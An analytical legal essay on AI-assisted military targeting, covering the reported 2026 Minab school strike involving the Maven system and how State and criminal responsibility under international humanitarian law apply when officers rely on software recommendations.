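The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Maven, a command and intelligence platform made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and supports everything from planning to targeting.

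A rate of 1,000 targets a day averages about one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long anyone spent on each target. If 40 reviewers each worked 12 hours that day, they would have had almost 29 minutes per target. If they had already spent 30 such days on the list, they would have had more than 14 hours. But if one commander had to approve all 1,000 in a single 12-hour shift, that commander would have had 43 seconds for each. The figure for Iran is therefore much weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than the 20 seconds that B., an officer, says he spent on one target.

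Steven Feldstein, a former US official, nevertheless told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window for reviewing targets. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave a similar account in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), saying Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Staff could in principle have used the time saved to check individual sites, but the order for an overwhelming first day had shortened the time for finalising targets.

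### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children, while the Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

The best-documented fact is that the building was visibly a school. It stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 it was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances. A 2018 image shows a football pitch, painted walls and play markings. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Reuters found the school also had its own website.

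How the school became a target is known mainly from unnamed officials, who described several failures:

- **Outdated intelligence:** The main military database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the site entered Maven with that classification.
- **An unheeded warning:** An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database.
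- **Over-reliance on AI:** Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information.
- **Missing reviewers:** The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans who had kept outdated data. This explanation is compatible with over-reliance on AI, because people decided both what to store in the database and how far to trust a program that used it. According to Pentagon figures reported by Military Times, Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. That error rate would not explain Minab if, as the officials say, the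 error was in the database before Maven received it.

Maven also included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Military Times reported that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, Dario Amodei, the company's CEO, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

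Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has also said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both are probably right, but a person can make the final call after careful thought or just by clicking to approve.

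### Whether anyone verified the school

The legal result depends little on which explanation of the Minab strike carries the most weight. If the cause was outdated intelligence, someone could have looked at a recent image. Lack of time is a poor excuse, because the building could not move, the United States chose the date of the attack, and the signs of a school had been visible for years. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which is a question of criminal liability with its own requirements.

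The 2019 warning makes it harder to judge the responsibility of whoever gave the approval. That person may never have seen it and could not have searched a database they did not know about. But the armed force had the information, and its commanders were responsible for a system that would get such information to the people who needed it, since an analyst who spots a school cannot protect the children in it without a way to correct the target database.

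The alleged over-reliance bears most directly on the standard of cognitive agency, under which someone must ensure that each required task is done. If the officials are right, some staff thought Maven was checking the age of the intelligence, while its maker considered this the government's job, so nobody may have done it. A person who approved the strike believing in good faith that the software had done the check would still have needed a reason for that belief. The officials could not explain why staff expected Maven to do it.

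After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some. This suggests such a check was technically possible, though not that it was available in February. A civilian harm team could have mapped the surroundings by the usual methods, but it is unclear whether that would have saved the school.

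The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. The inquiry began in March, and the officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

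### Records that would show whether a human judged

Both armed forces probably hold much of the evidence that could settle these disputes. An investigator would want to see:

- which images, reports and recordings the approver opened before approving, for how long, and how old they were;
- the approver's reasons, with earlier drafts that show what software wrote and what a person changed;
- how many recommendations each officer rejected or sent back, and why;
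- who set or changed the score thresholds and casualty limits, and when;
- the expected harm and military advantage that someone considered for each strike;
- any tests of the software, including the definitions the testers used;
- what the force later learned about the people it had killed.

No single item on this list is enough. A file may stay open for half an hour while the officer is away, and an officer who studied a site yesterday may need only 20 seconds today. The records are more useful together, because their pattern should differ depending on which account is right. If B. is right, the logs for the period he described should show very short reviews, few sources opened and almost no rejections except of women. If analysts independently examined each suggestion, they should also have rejected a good number of men, probably around one in ten.

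The most important record for Minab is the list of images that staff opened. If nobody opened an image taken after 2017, nobody verified that the site was still military. If someone did, investigators would need to ask what that person saw and whom they told.

Some records may look like evidence of judgement when they are not. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Similarly, a legal justification drafted by a language model can be complete and well argued even if no lawyer has read it. The drafts and access logs would show whether anyone had.

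Records of who died can be unreliable too. According to a Turkish summary, TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, Ben Daniel's article reports that when the Israeli army killed someone the software had marked, it listed that person as a "terrorist". If so, the army's figures would match the software's labels even when the labels were wrong. The summary also reports that by August 2026 the army had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides.

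## Who answers when reliance on a recommendation goes wrong

Suppose the records show that Adams took five seconds to approve a strike on a "weapons store", and that the building was a bakery. Nine civilians died. The State may have to answer for their deaths under the law of State responsibility, and Adams or others under criminal law. What Adams believed matters much more in the criminal case.

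### How the State becomes responsible

Under the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers widely regard as reflecting customary law, a claim against the State goes through four steps:

1. **Conduct:** Someone acted or failed to act. Adams approved the strike and did not check the label.
2. **Attribution:** The law treats that conduct as the State's. Adams belongs to the armed forces, so his conduct counts even if he exceeded his authority or ignored instructions. A contractor's conduct also counts if the contractor acted on the State's instructions or under its direction or control.
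3. **Breach:** The conduct conflicts with one of the State's obligations. Article 57 required everything feasible to verify the target, and Adams did nothing.
4. **Consequence:** The State must make full reparation. This means compensation, restoring what it can, and acknowledging the wrong. Other States that the breach has harmed may suspend obligations they owe it until it complies.

Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, trace formal judicial recognition of the duty of reparation to at least 1928. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, writes that the State's intention is irrelevant unless the rule it broke requires intent.

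The State cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its software. Adams thought the bakery was a weapons store because of the wrong label, but the label does not explain why he failed to check. In Pacholska's view, it makes no legal difference whether wrong information came from an advanced AI system or a human sentry, because what matters is whether the commander met the duty to verify.

The State's best excuse would be a mechanical malfunction, which the law usually treats as beyond the State's control. But a program that mislabels a bakery has not necessarily malfunctioned. If the army's tests had shown how often such labels were wrong, it should have expected such errors. Pacholska warns against treating every failure of military AI as a technical error.

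In practice, a State that is clearly responsible may never face a judge. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission could rule on State responsibility for violations of IHL, but Pacholska describes such a mandate as exceedingly rare.

### Whether a machine's conduct could belong to nobody

Lewis and Sweeney worry about a harder case, in which nobody can trace an AI system's conduct to a human acting for the State. Because the law attributes conduct to a State through the humans who act for it, the State might then escape responsibility for conduct that IHL is meant to govern. They call this a "responsibility gap".

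The gap is hard to find in decision support, because Adams's approval and his failure to check are both human conduct. It is more plausible with autonomous weapons. In Pacholska's example, a defensive weapon at a military base identifies approaching threats. One night, villagers fleeing an armed group walk towards the base carrying machetes for protection and do not heed its warnings. In one version of the story, sentries confirm that the villagers look hostile and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the weapon fires on its own.

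Pacholska argues that the State is responsible in the second version because a commander chose to use the weapon. That choice is an act of the State, so nobody has to attribute the weapon's later behaviour separately. This answers most of the worry, since someone almost always decides to deploy a system.

But the choice must also have breached a duty. Suppose the commander used a weapon in exactly the conditions for which the army had thoroughly tested it, and it killed the villagers anyway. The State's conduct is easy to identify, but it is hard to say what the commander did wrong. The gap is then in the rules on breach, and the same difficulty would arise if a well-trained sentry had made the error.

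Pacholska thinks it would be unfair to put such a commander on trial. She suggests that the law could treat fully autonomous weapons as "agents" of the State, so that the State would answer for them directly. Nobody has tried this in practice. She relies on the International Court of Justice's 1949 definition of an agent as "any person through whom it acts" and sees nothing in it that excludes objects, but the word "person" is an obvious difficulty for that reading.

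Her proposal would also weaken Lewis and Sweeney's argument, based partly on the rules on attribution, that a human must perform the duty. States could accept responsibility for a weapon's errors without counting its judgements as performance of their duties. Many legal systems already make owners pay for damage their animals cause, without treating the animals as the owners' representatives.

### Whether an honest mistake excuses the State

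Governments often describe strikes like the one on the bakery as mistakes. Hathaway and Khan point out that international law has no separate law of "mistakes" and that governments often use the word to avoid accountability. Whether the attacker breached the duty to verify is a separate question from whether an honest, reasonable mistake makes the attack on civilians lawful.

Hathaway and Khan draw on the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who distinguishes reasonable from unreasonable mistakes. An honest but unreasonable mistake inevitably breaches the rules on precautions, because a reasonable attacker would have made the feasible checks. Milanovic counts the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as such a mistake, because the crew relied on an outdated map and there were many ways to discover the error.

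No rule expressly covers a mistake that is honest and reasonable. Milanovic infers from the rules as a whole that such a mistake does not breach IHL. Another strike from 1999 shows how quickly a reasonable mistake can become an unreasonable one. A NATO pilot bombed a railway bridge in Serbia without knowing that a train was about to cross. The bomb hit the train and left the bridge standing, so the pilot fired a second one, which also hit the train. Ten people died. The committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal could not agree whether the second attack was reckless, but it recommended no investigation.

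Adams cannot rely on his mistake, because he had already failed to verify the target when he pressed the button. Baker might have made the same mistake after studying that morning's images and questioning the analyst. If nothing more was feasible, she met her duty to verify. Even then, the State might have broken the separate rule against directing attacks at civilians.

Lawyers disagree about that rule. Some read it objectively, so an attack on a bakery breaks it whatever Baker believed. Others think that "directing" an attack implies intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake can rule out. Pacholska finds modest support for the second reading. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 a British court described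 the rule as prohibiting "intentional attacks", although it may not have needed to decide the point. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also emphasise the commander's intent or good faith in their official positions.

Payments to victims do not show whether a state is legally responsible for a strike. States often compensate families without admitting liability, and Pacholska notes that they do so after both obvious violations and arguably lawful strikes. Her reading fits the duty to verify, which is not an obligation of result either. But her reading may leave the families of people killed by a reasonable mistake with no legal right to compensation.

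A mistake also becomes less reasonable each time it recurs. Hathaway and Khan analysed more than 1,300 American military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. They found repeated errors, such as misidentified targets and failures to detect civilians, and little effort to learn from them. They mention AI only to ask whether armed forces must find and fix a system's errors, but their analysis suggests that armed forces must. If a program has already led to strikes on three bakeries by mistaking their ovens for signs of a weapons store, the State can hardly call a fourth such strike a reasonable mistake, even if the officer who approved it did not know about the first three.

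### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A war crime is a serious breach of IHL, connected to an armed conflict and committed by someone with the required state of mind. Under Additional Protocol I, attacking civilians "wilfully" is a grave breach if it causes death or serious injury. An officer who knows a building is full of civilians and makes them the target acts wilfully, but Adams believed he was attacking a weapons store.

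The dispute is about recklessness, which means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, "wilfully" includes recklessness. The judges in the Galić case agreed, but held that "wilfully" does not include mere negligence.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires "intent and knowledge" for a conviction. Hathaway and Khan conclude that this excludes recklessness. An honest belief that the target is military therefore prevents a conviction at the ICC for intentionally attacking civilians, even if the belief is unreasonable. But they argue that the Statute restricts only the ICC, which deals with the gravest crimes, and that customary law still allows other courts to punish reckless attacks. Article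 10 supports this argument because it provides that the Statute does not limit international law for other purposes.

Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, takes the other side, stressing that international tribunals' rulings are only a subsidiary source of customary law. A series of judgments would then be weak evidence that States accept recklessness as enough. Jens Ohlin raises a different objection in *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (Opinio Juris, 2016). As Hathaway and Khan summarise it, commanders often know that a lawful strike will kill some civilians, so if recklessness counts as intent, every such strike might become an attack on civilians. Ohlin would prefer a new crime of recklessly attacking civilians.

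Hathaway and Khan consider incidental harm a separate issue, which seems right. Baker, deciding whether to strike a command post, knows that four civilians may die but has correctly identified her target, whereas Adams took the risk that his target was not military. Still, Cox's objection shows that a prosecutor outside the ICC could not count on winning a case based on recklessness.

Even then, Adams might be acquitted because he was unaware of the risk. The score of 87 per cent could help the prosecutor show that Adams knew the label might be wrong. But if he trusted the program completely or never looked at the score, he was probably only negligent. Automation bias could therefore cause him to fail in his duty and also help his defence.

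A commander who knows the program's error rate has a weaker defence. If one name in ten on a list of 1,000 is wrong, the commander can be almost certain that attacking everyone on it will kill civilians, without knowing which attacks will do so. A prosecutor could argue that this near-certainty amounts to knowledge. But courts assess war crimes incident by incident, as Hathaway and Khan observe, and the chance of error for any single name is only one in ten.

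The 2015 American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people, shows how these cases tend to end. The military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because it found that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. *Targeting, the Law of War, and the UCMJ* points out that the investigation cited no authority for distinguishing "human errors" from violations of the law of war. The crew's ignorance may explain why there was no crime, but it does not show that the armed force did everything feasible to verify the target.

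Some commentators make the opposite error and treat the failure to verify as the crime itself. After separatists shot down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014, William Burke White argued that even an accidental strike would be a war crime if the separatists had skipped basic checks. Negligence would then be enough for a war crime, but even the ICRC's broader standard requires more than negligence.

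### Treating software as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want to close this gap by adapting two existing forms of criminal liability.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military leaders can be guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Scharf and Bazzy would treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander would have to ensure that it was properly designed, tested and updated, monitor it, and stop it when necessary. The people responsible for its errors would face discipline. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a kind, because these people influence which targets the software recommends.

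Scharf and Bazzy's other model is accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit a crime. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel, as an accessory to crimes during an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied the attackers with weapons and support, knowing what they were likely to do. Scharf and Bazzy compare his conduct with knowingly deploying a system that carries a serious risk of unlawful strikes. They call such a system a "digital co-perpetrator", though only humans would face punishment.

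Scharf and Bazzy prefer this to strict liability, which would allow a conviction without proof of fault. International criminal law has traditionally required a guilty mind for serious crimes, and strict liability would need a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute. Few governments want new limits on their armed forces, and reopening the treaties could weaken the existing rules. Some supporters of strict liability rely on a doctrine that holds members of a group responsible for one another's foreseeable crimes. Scharf and Bazzy reply that this doctrine still requires some fault, that a Cambodian tribunal found it had no basis in the customary law of 1975, and that the ICC has never applied it.

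The proposal would give developers and commanders a reason to learn how their systems fail, since ignorance would protect them less. Scharf and Bazzy concede that it faces practical problems. A commander may be unable to foresee an opaque program's errors, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct how the program worked if it has changed since the strike. Many people also contribute to each result, so it is hard to show who caused it.

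The legal problems seem more serious. Command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, and software cannot commit one because it has no intent. If Adams is also innocent because he honestly believed the label, there may be no crime for his commander to answer for. A developer whose program misleads Adams also differs from Katanga, who helped people who meant to attack a village. The developer has helped someone who meant to destroy weapons, so there is no group with a criminal purpose.

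Scharf and Bazzy would also extend accessory liability to people who "should have known" what their contribution would enable. This is a negligence standard, whereas Katanga's conviction rested on what he knew. Scharf and Bazzy say courts could make these changes without new legal instruments, but the ICC cannot convict people of conduct that its Statute does not make a crime. Their proposal is therefore better understood as an argument for changing the law than as a description of it.

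Hathaway and Khan doubt that more individual liability would prevent errors that come from faulty systems. They would put more weight on the State's duty to correct those systems. Correcting the system seems the better remedy for the bakery strike, because imprisoning Adams would leave the program and the five-second reviews in place.

### From the developer to the approving officer

Under present law, criminal liability along the chain depends mostly on what each person knew.

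| Person | Possible criminal liability | Unlikely to be an international crime |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knowingly helping a group commit war crimes, for instance by building a program to mark civilians as fighters | Careless coding or poor training data |
| Legal reviewer | Knowingly helping such a group by approving the program | An honest but mistaken legal opinion |
| Commander | Ordering attacks that the commander knows will hit civilians unlawfully, or failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes | Failing to prevent a subordinate's honest mistake |
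| Approving officer | Attacking people the officer knows are civilians or, in some courts, doing so recklessly | Honestly trusting a wrong label through carelessness |

The commander's liability also depends on the court. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that a person who gives an order while aware of a "substantial likelihood" that it will lead to a crime can be guilty of ordering that crime. Under that standard, a commander who told officers to approve every name, knowing that many were civilians, would be at serious risk of conviction, but one who had read favourable test results and believed them would not.

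A State can be responsible for mistakes that are not crimes. If the developer works for the armed forces, the faulty design is the State's own conduct. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires States to review the legality of new weapons, and an inadequate review can breach it. Scharf and Bazzy conclude that Article 36 does not bind Israel, which is not a party to the Protocol.

In the bakery case, the developer may have used poor data, the reviewer may have missed the problem, and the commander may have trusted the tests. Adams believed the label. Perhaps none of them committed a war crime, although the army could discipline Adams, as the American military disciplined personnel after Kunduz. The State would still owe reparation for the nine deaths, because Adams did not do what was feasible to verify the target.
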